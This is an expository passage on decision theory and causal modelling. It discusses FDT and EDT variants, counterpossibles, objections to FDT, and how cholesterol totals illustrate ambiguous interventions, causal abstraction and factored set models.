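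A letter about termites shows why it might be. A truthful predictor writes to a homeowner that she sends the letter only if either the house is sound and the owner will pay her $1,000, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. Termites will cost the owner $1,000,000. Ordinary EDT pays, because given the letter, paying means that the house is sound. But if p is the prior probability of termites, an owner who would pay loses p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, while one who would refuse loses p × $1,000,000. Updateless EDT therefore refuses, as CDT and FDT do.

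MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless EDT seems to disagree with FDT only on problems whose coherence philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. But the original objection to EDT still applies in these cases, to decision rules rather than individual acts. If a gene influences which decision rule people follow, then conditioning on the rule changes the probability that they have the gene.

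### Predictions that an agent can falsify

In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor simply fills the box if it expects the agent to take one box. If the agent takes one box exactly when the million is missing, any prediction the predictor acts on will be wrong, so the predictor can't be 99% reliable. The graph contains a loop because the act influences the prediction and the prediction influences the act.

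One author deals with this by banning contrary agents. MacDermott and colleagues instead require that an accurate prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than her decision. In their version, the predictor asks what she would do on seeing the million. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the million out. She then takes only the empty box, but the prediction is still correct because it was about what she would do on seeing the million. The arrows run from the rule to the prediction and from the prediction to the act, so there is no loop. The condition is also useful for EDT and CDT, because the problem is in the scenario rather than in how any theory chooses.

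### Supposing an impossibility

If F returns "one box", an FDT agent who considers taking two boxes has to suppose that F returns "two boxes", which is as impossible as 678 × 987 having a different product. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning with counterpossibles, and that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they can't define one. Their formula instead assumes a graph that already includes the logical arrows. They say it isn't clear how to find those arrows, or even whether Pearl's framework can accommodate them satisfactorily, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Kocurek addresses this problem in *Counterpossibles, Functional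 Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, and distinguishes it from the complaint that FDT gives strange advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their approach by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be necessarily true. They add that an agent needs answers only to narrow questions, such as what a predictor would have forecast. The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful for an agent who has already worked out what she will do than for one who hasn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their FDT agent is almost certain she will take one box, yet she must still say what would happen if her function returned two. A mathematician who has just seen a proof of the conjecture is in the same position, and it is much less obvious what she should say would follow if the conjecture were false.

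Soares and Fallenstein tried to avoid using arrows by turning to updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Their procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that the outcome would follow if the agent's algorithm returned a certain policy, and it recommends the policy in the first proof it finds. The procedure relies on these proofs to find every copy of the agent.

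Logical implication can misidentify the best policy because a false premise implies everything. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low have payoffs 3, 2 and 1, and we search for the best one for an algorithm that always returns Low. One can prove in arithmetic that the algorithm does not return Medium, and therefore that if it returned Medium, the payoff would be 3. The search may then name Medium as the best policy. This can't happen when the algorithm is the search itself, because a proof that it won't choose a policy would lead it to choose that policy, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand "what would happen if".

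Being a good predictor can also hurt, as Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a game that Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who believes that her opponent can simulate her writes 9. The opponent runs the proof search, predicts the 9 and writes 1.

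Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". Such agents exist, or could exist, so the supposition is contingent. These agents might not follow FDT, but he sees no reason why that should matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different function. They replied that the predictor has modelled her actual function, so she must also imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function had behaved differently, which is the same impossibility. This is not convincing for Newcomb's problem, because if she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that agent and forecast accordingly, which is not impossible. The reply works better for a twin with a separate origin, such as an alien that happens to decide in the same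 way. The alien would have been the same even if she had been a different kind of agent, so FDT's claim that she should cooperate with it does seem to depend on the shared function.

### What to forget when setting a logical node

*Operationalizing FDT* begins with a difficulty that arises even if the logical graph is available. The agent may already have observed variables downstream of her choice. In an ordinary causal graph, these variables normally lie in the future, so she hasn't observed them. In the graph for Parfit's hitchhiker, however, the node "my algorithm pays" has an arrow to "I am in the city", and the agent has already observed that she is in the city when she chooses.

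The post gives her 1,000 for being rescued and takes away 1 for paying. If she sets her node to "pay" but keeps the knowledge that she is in the city, paying gives 999 and refusing gives 1,000. If she forgets that knowledge first, paying gives 999 and refusing gives 0. So the definition of the operation has to say whether she forgets what she has observed downstream, and also whether she deletes the arrows into the node, as in ordinary surgery. That makes four options:

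| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Delete incoming arrows | Option 1: refuses to pay | Option 2: pays |
| Keep incoming arrows | Option 3: ordinary EDT, refuses to pay | Option 4: pays |

The post rejects options 1 and 3 as versions of FDT, because an agent following them would pay only if she had made some kind of commitment. It doesn't settle the choice between options 2 and 4, though its best guess is to delete the arrows. These options differ in a puzzle where you find a proof, early in life, that exactly one of two things will happen: you will die soon or you will burn $10. Burning the money has no influence on your death, even a logical one. An agent following option 4 burns the money, while one following option 2 does not. The post also questions whether anyone could ever be in this position unless the two facts were somehow connected.

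Forgetting can also lead an agent to accept bad bets. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes an agent once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The agent never remembers an earlier waking, and each time she wakes she can bet on the coin. If she treats being awake as evidence, she may give tails a probability of 2/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she also reasons that her choice determines both of the bets she makes when the coin lands tails, she counts the winnings from tails double and accepts odds of 4 to 1. Over many tosses, bets on tails win only twice as often as bets on heads, so the right odds are 2 to 1.

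The post proposes to fix this by having FDT agents never change their probabilities in response to observations, though they may still learn from logical arguments. It admits that this requires an ugly and arbitrary boundary between arguments and observations. Multiplying 678 by 987 in your head would count as an argument, but reading the product off a calculator would count as an observation.

### Three ways to find logical arrows

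*Operationalizing FDT* proposes to define logical arrows by conditional independence, in the way that the Markov condition connects ordinary arrows with probabilities. It sketches three sources for the independences:

1. The agent's own probabilities for logical facts. These work only while she is unsure of the facts, so she would need some way to forget what she knows or return to an earlier state of mind.
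2. A logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences from the previous section. Its prices on an earlier day would serve as the earlier state of mind.
3. The arguments for each fact. Two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less than proving each separately. Since proofs are often unnecessary for confidence, the post would extend this to informal arguments.

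The third proposal resembles Janzing and Schölkopf's use of description length, and it works even if the agent already knows all the facts. One reader objected that it can only detect positive dependence. Two facts can be proved by writing a proof of one after a proof of the other, so proving them together never takes noticeably more than the total for proving each separately. The proposal therefore has no equivalent of one fact making another less likely.

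All three share a limitation with ordinary causal discovery, in that several graphs can fit the same independences. According to the post, real graphs will probably have enough variables to settle the direction of most arrows. In the hitchhiker problem, for example, the driver might also refuse to stop when she is short of fuel. Her fuel and the agent's algorithm are independent, but they become dependent once you learn that she drove past. This pattern indicates that her decision is a collider, so the arrow runs from the algorithm to her decision.

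The twin case offers no such clue. MacDermott and colleagues say they model the situation from one agent's point of view. If you are the one deliberating, they draw an arrow from your decision rule to your twin's, but your twin would draw it the other way. Both graphs give the same probabilities, and each leads the agent who uses it to the choice FDT recommends. But they can't both describe a single direction of influence, and the direction of an ordinary causal arrow doesn't depend on who is choosing. Yudkowsky's shared node avoids this conflict if the two programs are the same.

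According to the post, an agent should in practice write down the arrows that seem right, check them against the independences, and revise any that fail, though a proper theory would not need the first step.

### MacAskill's objections

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill first objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. The transparent boxes are a mild example. In a harsher one from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of people who would refuse. Always refusing costs $900 on average and always paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. It still recommends this when the demand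 has arrived and the agent knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, so the agent loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because agents disposed to refuse do better on average. But the $900 is an average that includes many people who never receive a demand, and an agent who has received one knows she is not among them. A defender of FDT has to explain why their good fortune should count in her decision. Pointing out that FDT agents do better overall isn't enough, since critics of FDT agree that they do in cases like this one.

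Even that claim needs a restriction, because anyone can invent a problem that punishes a particular theory's followers. Yudkowsky and Soares limit it to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. For example, if someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines everybody who acts as the copy does, the fine depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always pays it.

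MacAskill also objects that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, Sjölander's predictor uses the agent's age and education. It may have an excellent record, but its predictions don't depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Defenders of FDT can welcome this result, since such a predictor is more like the lesion than like a twin. But it means that FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works, not just on how reliable it is.

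This leads to his objection that FDT is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the world can reverse its recommendation. If a predictor changed by tiny steps from consulting a table of ages to modelling the agent's reasoning, FDT's recommendation would flip at some step. One reply is that CDT has the same feature, since a tiny physical change can determine whether an act influences an outcome or is only correlated with it. This reply seems right, but causal theorists can at least describe an experiment that would show where the change occurs.

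His last objection is that there is no real fact about which algorithm a physical process carries out. Suppose your opponent's machine, built by strangers, prints 0 whenever your program prints 1 on the same input, and 1 whenever yours prints 0. The machine could be running your function in another notation, or the opposite function. Its circuits need not determine which description is correct. Soares and Fallenstein raise a practical version of this problem by asking how an agent could recognise her own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code.

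Defenders of FDT reply that people plainly have a working idea of when two processes reason alike, even though nobody has defined it. They could also say that it doesn't matter which description of the machine we use, because its output varies with the agent's under both, and an arrow that reverses the answer represents this as well as a shared node does. But then FDT needs another way to decide which processes get an arrow. Correlation with the agent's output can't be enough, because then the lesion would get one too.

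## Abstract variables and overlapping descriptions

Whether a machine runs your function or the opposite one can depend on how someone describes the machine. The choice of description also matters for ordinary physical variables. Modularity is the assumption that you can set one variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others. It fails when a graph contains both an abstract variable, such as a total or an average, and the variables that make it up.

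### One total, two diets

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

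Suppose total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL, and risk is LDL minus HDL. A doctor tells a patient to lower her total to 200, and either of two diets would do it.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 140 | 80 | 220 | 60 |
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Diet B | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40 |

If her utility is minus the risk, "set the total to 200" has a utility of −100 by diet A and −40 by diet B, compared with −60 for changing nothing. The option has no expected utility until someone specifies how to carry it out. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

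The patient can still evaluate an option such as joining a clinic that assigns its patients a diet. If the clinic assigns diet A to a quarter of its patients, joining is worth 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × (−40) = −55, so she should join. If it assigns diet A to half of them, joining is worth −70 and she should not join. Her total would fall to 200 in either case.

The hose that stopped the sprinkler raised a similar problem, but in that case one could look for a way to wet the pavement without affecting the sprinkler. A total offers no such option, because changing it requires changing at least one of its parts.

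### What data on the total can show

Spirtes and Scheines give their own figures for a version in which each kind of cholesterol is either low or high. HDL is high in 20% of people, and LDL is high in 40%, independently of HDL.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Share of people | Rate of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| Low | High | Medium | 12% | 10% |
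| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people with a medium total, the rate of heart disease is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44, or about 61%. But a treatment that gives someone a medium total leads to a rate of either 80% or 10%, depending on which combination it produces. The 61% figure is the right forecast only for a treatment that produces the two combinations in the proportions found in the population. An evidential agent who conditions on "my total is medium" always gets a number, but it may not be the rate under any treatment she could choose.

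A randomised trial doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who used a drug that raises HDL would report a rate of 10%, and they couldn't tell from their results that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 80%.

Ambiguity can also cause errors in methods that learn graphs from data. Suppose HDL causes disease A, LDL causes disease B, and researchers measure only A, B, heart disease and total cholesterol. A and B are independent of each other, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. A standard search algorithm treats this pattern as evidence that total cholesterol is a collider, and its output implies that changing total cholesterol has no effect on A or B. But A occurs in 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL, so a drug that raises total cholesterol by raising HDL would make A far more common. Spirtes and Scheines say that an algorithm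 that allows for ambiguous manipulations should return "can't tell".

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In Spirtes and Scheines's second example, the rate of heart disease is 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium one and 80% for a high one, regardless of the parts that make it up. Both ways of reaching a medium total give 30%, so they call the effect determinate. The effect on the first disease is still 20% or 90%, depending on how the medium total is reached. Whether "set the total to medium" is a usable description of an option therefore depends on which outcomes the agent cares about.

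Data can reveal a determinate effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, because LDL and HDL then give no further information about the disease once the total is known. The usual faithfulness assumption excludes this independence, since a graph with arrows from LDL and HDL to heart disease does not imply it. Spirtes and Scheines relax the assumption to allow it.

### Arrows from the parts to the total

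Trying to remove the ambiguity by putting all the variables in one graph, with arrows from LDL and HDL to both the total and the risk, makes matters worse. To compute do(total = 200), surgery deletes the arrows into the total and leaves the patient's LDL at 140 and her HDL at 80, so her total is 200 although its parts add up to 220. Her risk stays at 60, which is wrong for both diets. It would also stay at 60 for a total of 100 or 300, so a causal agent using this graph would see no reason to prefer one target to another.

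Suppose the graph also contains a laboratory's reading of total cholesterol. Surgery works properly on the reading, because a technician can write "200" on the report without changing the patient's blood. The arrow from LDL to the reading represents a causal influence, whereas the arrow from LDL to the total represents arithmetic. Spirtes and Scheines draw the arithmetical arrows in bold and treat any manipulation of the total as a manipulation of LDL and HDL.

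According to MacDermott and colleagues, a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. There is one way to measure a total but many ways to set it, so "intervene on the total" is underspecified. The variable "your decision rule" in the twin prisoner's dilemma has the same problem.

### Independent fixability

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) defends his account of causation against critics. On this account, a cause is something one can intervene on to change its effects. He requires the variables in a causal model to be independently fixable, meaning that each variable can take any of its values in combination with any values of the others. These combinations only have to be allowed by definitions and logic, so the requirement can hold even if no existing drug changes LDL cholesterol alone.

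LDL, HDL and total cholesterol fail the test because an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 80 rule out a total of 200. Leaving out any one of the three repairs the model, provided the total is never smaller than the part that remains, but the choice affects the calculated effect of raising HDL. In a model with LDL and HDL, raising HDL by 20 lowers the risk by 20. In a model with HDL and the total, the risk is the total minus twice HDL, so raising HDL by 20 lowers the risk by 40. Both answers are correct, but they are about different acts, since the first model holds LDL fixed and the second holds the total fixed, which requires LDL to fall by 20. A patient who is told the effect of raising HDL by 20 therefore needs to know what the modeller held fixed.

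The test also applies to Newcomb's problem. In the earlier graph, a disposition caused the act, and agents always acted on their disposition. Surgery on the act makes sense only if an agent disposed to take one box could take both, even if no agent ever does. If the disposition is a state of the agent's brain, this is possible, because her hand could slip. If "disposed to take one box" merely means that she will take one box, it is a contradiction for her to take both, and surgery on the act is as meaningless as surgery on the total.

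### Higher-level causes

Philosophers of mind face a version of this problem. Many hold that mental states supervene on brain states, which means a person's mental state can't change unless her brain state does. Suppose we ask whether a pain makes someone move her hand. On Woodward's original definition, an intervention on the pain must not affect the hand by any route that bypasses the pain. But whatever changes the pain also changes the brain, and the brain affects the hand.

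Baumgartner argued that nobody can intervene on the pain in the required sense, and that the pain therefore causes nothing on Woodward's theory. The argument would also apply to temperatures, prices and cholesterol totals.

Woodward replied by amending the definition so that an intervention on a higher-level variable may also change the lower-level variables on which it supervenes. A test of the higher-level variable's effects need not hold those lower-level variables fixed. A diet can then count as an intervention on total cholesterol even though it changes LDL and HDL.

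Baumgartner objects that the amended theory makes claims about higher-level causes empty. Every intervention on the pain also changes the brain, so no experiment could distinguish a world where the pain moves the hand from one where only the brain state does. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest version of the argument against Woodward and then propose a new way to overcome it.

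The objection is serious for anyone who wants evidence that a higher-level cause contributes something of its own, but it matters less to a patient choosing a diet. If the total has a determinate effect on her heart, her forecast is the same whether the total or its parts cause that effect. If the effect is not determinate, she can call both diets interventions on the total under Woodward's amendment, but she can't work out from this whether to expect a risk of 100 or 40.

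### Doing one thing or another

"Set the total to 200" is shorthand for a long disjunction that includes "set LDL to 150 and HDL to 50" and "set LDL to 120 and HDL to 80". A general method for evaluating disjunctive actions would therefore handle abstract variables too. Pearl explains in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017) that surgery provides no such method, because "X = x₂ or X = x₃" does not assign X a value.

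Lewis's imaging, which shifts probability to the closest remaining possibilities, does give an answer. Let Z stand for the variables that the action does not affect. Pearl treats possibilities with the same value of Z as equally close, and divides the probability among them in proportion to how likely they were before. The result is

P(y | do(x₂ or x₃)) = Σ_z P(z) × [P(y | x₂, z) × P(x₂ | z) + P(y | x₃, z) × P(x₃ | z)] / [P(x₂ | z) + P(x₃ | z)]

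This formula describes someone who observes Z and then chooses x₂ or x₃ at random, in their usual ratio. Imaging therefore assumes a particular policy, which may not be what the agent or anyone else would do.

In Pearl's example, a taxi driver has dropped you at the first of a town's three restaurants, and the food is terrible. The question is whether you should have asked for either of the other two. Drivers take 80% of passengers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. If nothing else is known, imaging gives the second and third restaurants a probability of 0.5 each.

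Now suppose that the third restaurant pays 10% of drivers to take everybody there. The other drivers take 8/9 of their passengers to the first restaurant and 1/9 to the second. The overall shares are the same as before. But if drivers are not allowed to go to the first restaurant, the other 90% will take all their passengers to the second, so the second now has a probability of 0.9.

If dinner is worth 10 at the second restaurant and nothing at the third, the request is worth 5 on the first calculation and 9 on the second. "Take us to the second restaurant" is worth 10 on both. "Take us to the second or the third" is also worth 10 on both if you make the choice yourself, since you would choose the better one.

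Pearl presents the arguments for both imaging and surgery. A defender of imaging says that an agent who believes in the two types of driver should accept 0.9, and that one who knows nothing about them can't do better than 0.5. A defender of surgery says that the method's failure to give an answer is a useful warning, and that one can give at most an interval between the values of the two specific actions. An interval is sometimes enough for a decision. If every diet that reached a total of 200 had a risk below 60, the patient could accept the doctor's advice without asking for details. But one of diets A and B has a risk above 60 and the other below, so she has to ask which diet the doctor means.

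Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, extend structural models to such cases by computing the probability of the outcome in each modified model that makes the disjunction true, then taking a weighted average. For an agent, the average is useful only if the weights match the chances that her instruction will lead to each result. In the taxi example, those chances depend on the drivers.

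### Independences that no graph can match

Abstract variables also disturb the connection between graphs and independence. Suppose the laboratory's reading equals the total plus a random measurement error. Three facts then hold:

- Given the total, the levels of LDL and HDL give no further information about the reading.
- Given both levels, the total gives no further information about the reading.
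- The reading depends on the total.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this form, with an average in place of the total, to show that no graph has d-separations that match all the independences. D-separation obeys a rule called intersection. If a graph separates the reading from the levels given the total, and from the total given the levels, then it must also separate the reading from all of them with nothing given. But the reading does depend on them, so a graph that matches the first two independences must also imply a third that is false.

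The same rule holds for probabilities when every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Here the definition of the total makes most combinations impossible, so the rule can fail.

The chain levels → total → reading satisfies the Markov condition but not faithfulness, because with an arrow from the total to the reading, the graph doesn't imply the second independence. An agent who reads independences off this chain will miss that one, but those she finds will all hold. A search algorithm that assumes faithfulness has a more serious problem, because no graph of these variables is faithful.

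Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published an extended test in 1990, which they called D-separation with a capital D. The modeller marks the variables that are exact functions of their parents. Such a variable counts as known as soon as its parents are known. For example, suppose two laboratories each measure the total with independent errors:

first reading ← total → second reading

The two readings are independent given LDL and HDL, because LDL and HDL determine the total. Ordinary d-separation treats the path between the readings as open, since the total itself has not been conditioned on, but the extended test treats it as blocked.

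The extended test only covers inference from parents to child, and it doesn't use the particular function that relates them. If HDL causes two diseases, the diseases are independent given LDL and the total, because subtracting LDL from the total gives HDL. The test misses this independence and could not detect it from the graph alone, because another function of LDL and HDL, such as the larger of the two, would not always reveal HDL.

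A different problem arises with two fair coins and a variable for whether they match. A graph with no arrows violates the Markov condition even though each pair of variables is independent, as explained in the discussion of error terms. A graph with arrows from both coins to the match satisfies the condition, but wrongly suggests that each coin is correlated with the match. Two other graphs, each with arrows from the match and one coin to the other coin, fit the probabilities equally well.

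Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish independences that come from the structure of a process from those that depend on exact probabilities. Suppose the second coin lands heads 51% of the time. If the first coin lands heads, the two then match with probability 0.51, and if it lands tails, with probability 0.49. The first coin and the match are no longer independent. The two coins are still independent of each other, and would be whatever their biases. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin instead, an evident slip, because the match stays independent of the first coin as long as the second is fair.)

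### Causal abstraction

One remedy is to keep the detailed variables and the summaries in separate models and require the models to agree. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It uses a function τ that turns each detailed state into a summary, and a function ω that matches each permitted intervention i on the detailed model with an intervention ω(i) on the summary model. The two models are consistent if, for every permitted i,

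the distribution of τ(detailed state) under do(i) = the distribution of the summary under do(ω(i))

Intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. The function ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one detailed intervention extends another by setting more variables, its counterpart must not set fewer variables than the other's counterpart.

Suppose a summary model contains only the total and the risk, with an arrow from the total to the risk. If the risk were half the total, diets A and B would both lead to a total of 200 and a risk of 100, as would setting the total to 200 in the summary model. If the risk is instead LDL minus HDL, the two diets lead to risks of 100 and 40. Both diets correspond to setting the total to 200, but the summary model gives only one risk for that total, so at least one diet breaks the condition.

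Restricting the permitted interventions can restore the condition. Suppose that the only treatment is a drug that can bring the total to any level but always leaves three times as much LDL as HDL. The risk is then half the total after every intervention, so the summary model is accurate for all of them. The model would be inaccurate for a second drug that leaves a ratio of 3 to 2, since a total of 200 would then mean a risk of 40 rather than 100. Pearl's main argument for causal models was that they can evaluate actions their builders had not thought of. A summary model can do this only for new actions that affect the details in the same way as the old ones.

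Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), thought that this definition counted too many pairs of models as consistent. It compares the models under one distribution of the error terms, so a lucky choice of distribution can hide a difference in how they work. For example, suppose you place a coin heads or tails up and win if it matches someone else's fair coin toss. In a second game, you win if the other coin lands heads, whatever you do. Your chance of winning is 50% for both acts in both games, so one model passes as a summary of the other. But if the other coin is biased to land heads 60% of the time, your chance in the first game is 60% if you choose heads and 40% if you choose tails, while in the second it is 60% either way.

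Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement for every distribution of the error terms. They also derive ω from τ, so a modeller can't choose a convenient matching of interventions. In their strictest version, each summary variable has a separate group of detailed variables. A summary model may then contain total cholesterol but not HDL as well, because HDL is part of the total.

Few real summaries pass these tests exactly. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern defined approximate abstraction in 2019. A small error in the summary can cause an agent only a limited loss. Suppose that, however anyone carries out a coarse option, its true expected utility is within ε of the summary model's figure. An agent who picks the best coarse option then gets at most 2ε less than the best detailed option would give her, because the model can overrate her choice by ε and underrate the best alternative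 by ε. If the model gives a total of 200 a risk of 70, then ε is at least 30, which is too large to be of much use to someone whose present risk is 60.

More recent work questions how much we can conclude from agreement between models. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald ask which acts in the world count as which interventions in a model. They prove that it is circular to define an intervention on the total as any act that changes the total and otherwise has the effects the model predicts, because no act could then produce data that refuted the model. A researcher who believed that lowering the total always lowers the risk could dismiss diet A as not a true intervention on the total.

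Researchers also use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated τ can be. This result resembles MacAskill's complaint that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. It suggests that defenders of FDT would have to say which functions τ are acceptable before they could use causal abstraction to identify copies of an agent.

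Causal abstraction gives an agent a clear test of whether a coarse description of her options is safe to use. But someone must already know the detailed model to apply the test, so the researchers who had never heard of LDL and HDL could not have used it.

### Starting from independent factors

Pearl's methods for learning causes from data also begin with a chosen list of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that the conclusions depend heavily on this list, and that a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason from the wrong variable. He starts instead with a set of possibilities and asks how to divide it into factors. A factorisation describes each possibility by one value for each factor, and every combination of values corresponds to exactly one possibility.

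Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Number and colour together identify each of the four possibilities, but so do number and bleenness, or colour and bleenness. These three pairs are the only factorisations of the set, apart from the trivial one with a single factor. Larger sets can have many more, and a set of 12 possibilities has 13,638,241.

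Probabilities can favour one factorisation over the others, because factors must be independent. Suppose that 60% of symbols are 1s and 80% are blue, independently. A 0 is then bleen 80% of the time and a 1 only 20% of the time, so number and bleenness can't both be factors.

Garrabrant defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. In the example, the data show that number and colour are independent, so their histories should not overlap. Colour and bleenness together fix the number, so the number's history must lie within their combined histories. Because the number's history does not overlap with colour's, it lies entirely within bleenness's. The same argument applies to colour. Number and colour therefore both come before bleenness, which formalises the idea that they are the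 more basic concepts.

If 0 and 1 are equally likely, and blue and green are too, each pair of the three variables is independent. The same argument would then put each variable strictly before the others, which is impossible. So a factored set can't represent all three independences, and we have to treat some of them as accidental. Factored sets therefore need an assumption much like faithfulness, and the case of the two fair coins remains unsolved if we have only the probabilities.

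### Parts and totals in one model

Garrabrant and colleagues developed these ideas into factored space models, in which some factors may be hidden. Every variable is a function of the factors, and a total is a variable in the same sense as its parts. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

Conditioning on an event can enlarge a variable's history, because the event can connect factors that were separate. For example, given that two coins match, the history of the first coin contains both coins, because either one now determines the other. A variable's history given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within that event, provided that the event places no restriction linking those factors to the rest.

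The laboratory reading, which no graph could handle, has a simple factored model. Suppose the factors are LDL, HDL and the measurement error.

| Given | History of the levels | History of the total | History of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | LDL, HDL | LDL, HDL | LDL, HDL, error |
| The total | LDL, HDL | None | Error |
| Both levels | None | None | Error |

The levels and the reading have separate histories given the total. Given the levels, the total's value is certain, so it has no history and is independent of the reading. The histories of the total and the reading overlap when nothing is given. These are the three facts listed earlier.

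Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given the third under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. To establish structural independence, it is enough to show that the independence holds under all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities. The theorem includes the corresponding result for d-separation as a special case.

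Spirtes and Scheines's idea of a determinate effect also fits this framework. If the risk depends only on the total and some unrelated error, then, given the total, the risk and the LDL and HDL levels have separate histories. If the risk is LDL minus HDL, their histories overlap, and the agent can tell from this that "a total of 200" is too coarse a description.

The original theory covers only finite sets, so it excludes continuous variables such as cholesterol. *Countably Factored Spaces* extends it to compact metric spaces, which include bounded continuous ranges, and to infinitely many factors. Inference is less developed, and Garrabrant did not know whether any procedure could always decide if a given order in time follows from a list of independences.

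Factors are useful for describing options because every combination of their values is possible, so they always pass Woodward's test. An option that sets one factor and leaves the others alone is never ambiguous. But few real options are like this, and the theory has no counterpart to the do-operator for variables that are not factors.

Garrabrant and colleagues' method for converting a graph into a factored space gives each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. The smoking lesion problem therefore has five factors: whether the agent has the gene, whether she would smoke with it, whether she would smoke without it, whether she would get cancer with it, and whether she would get cancer without it. "She smokes" is then an abstract variable, and there are several ways to make it true. Setting both smoking factors to "yes" doesn't change the probability that she has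 the gene, so it gives the earlier 30% risk of cancer, as graph surgery does. Conditioning on smoking makes the gene more likely and gives 42%. Both calculations can be done in the factored space, but it doesn't specify which one gives her risk of cancer if she chooses to smoke.
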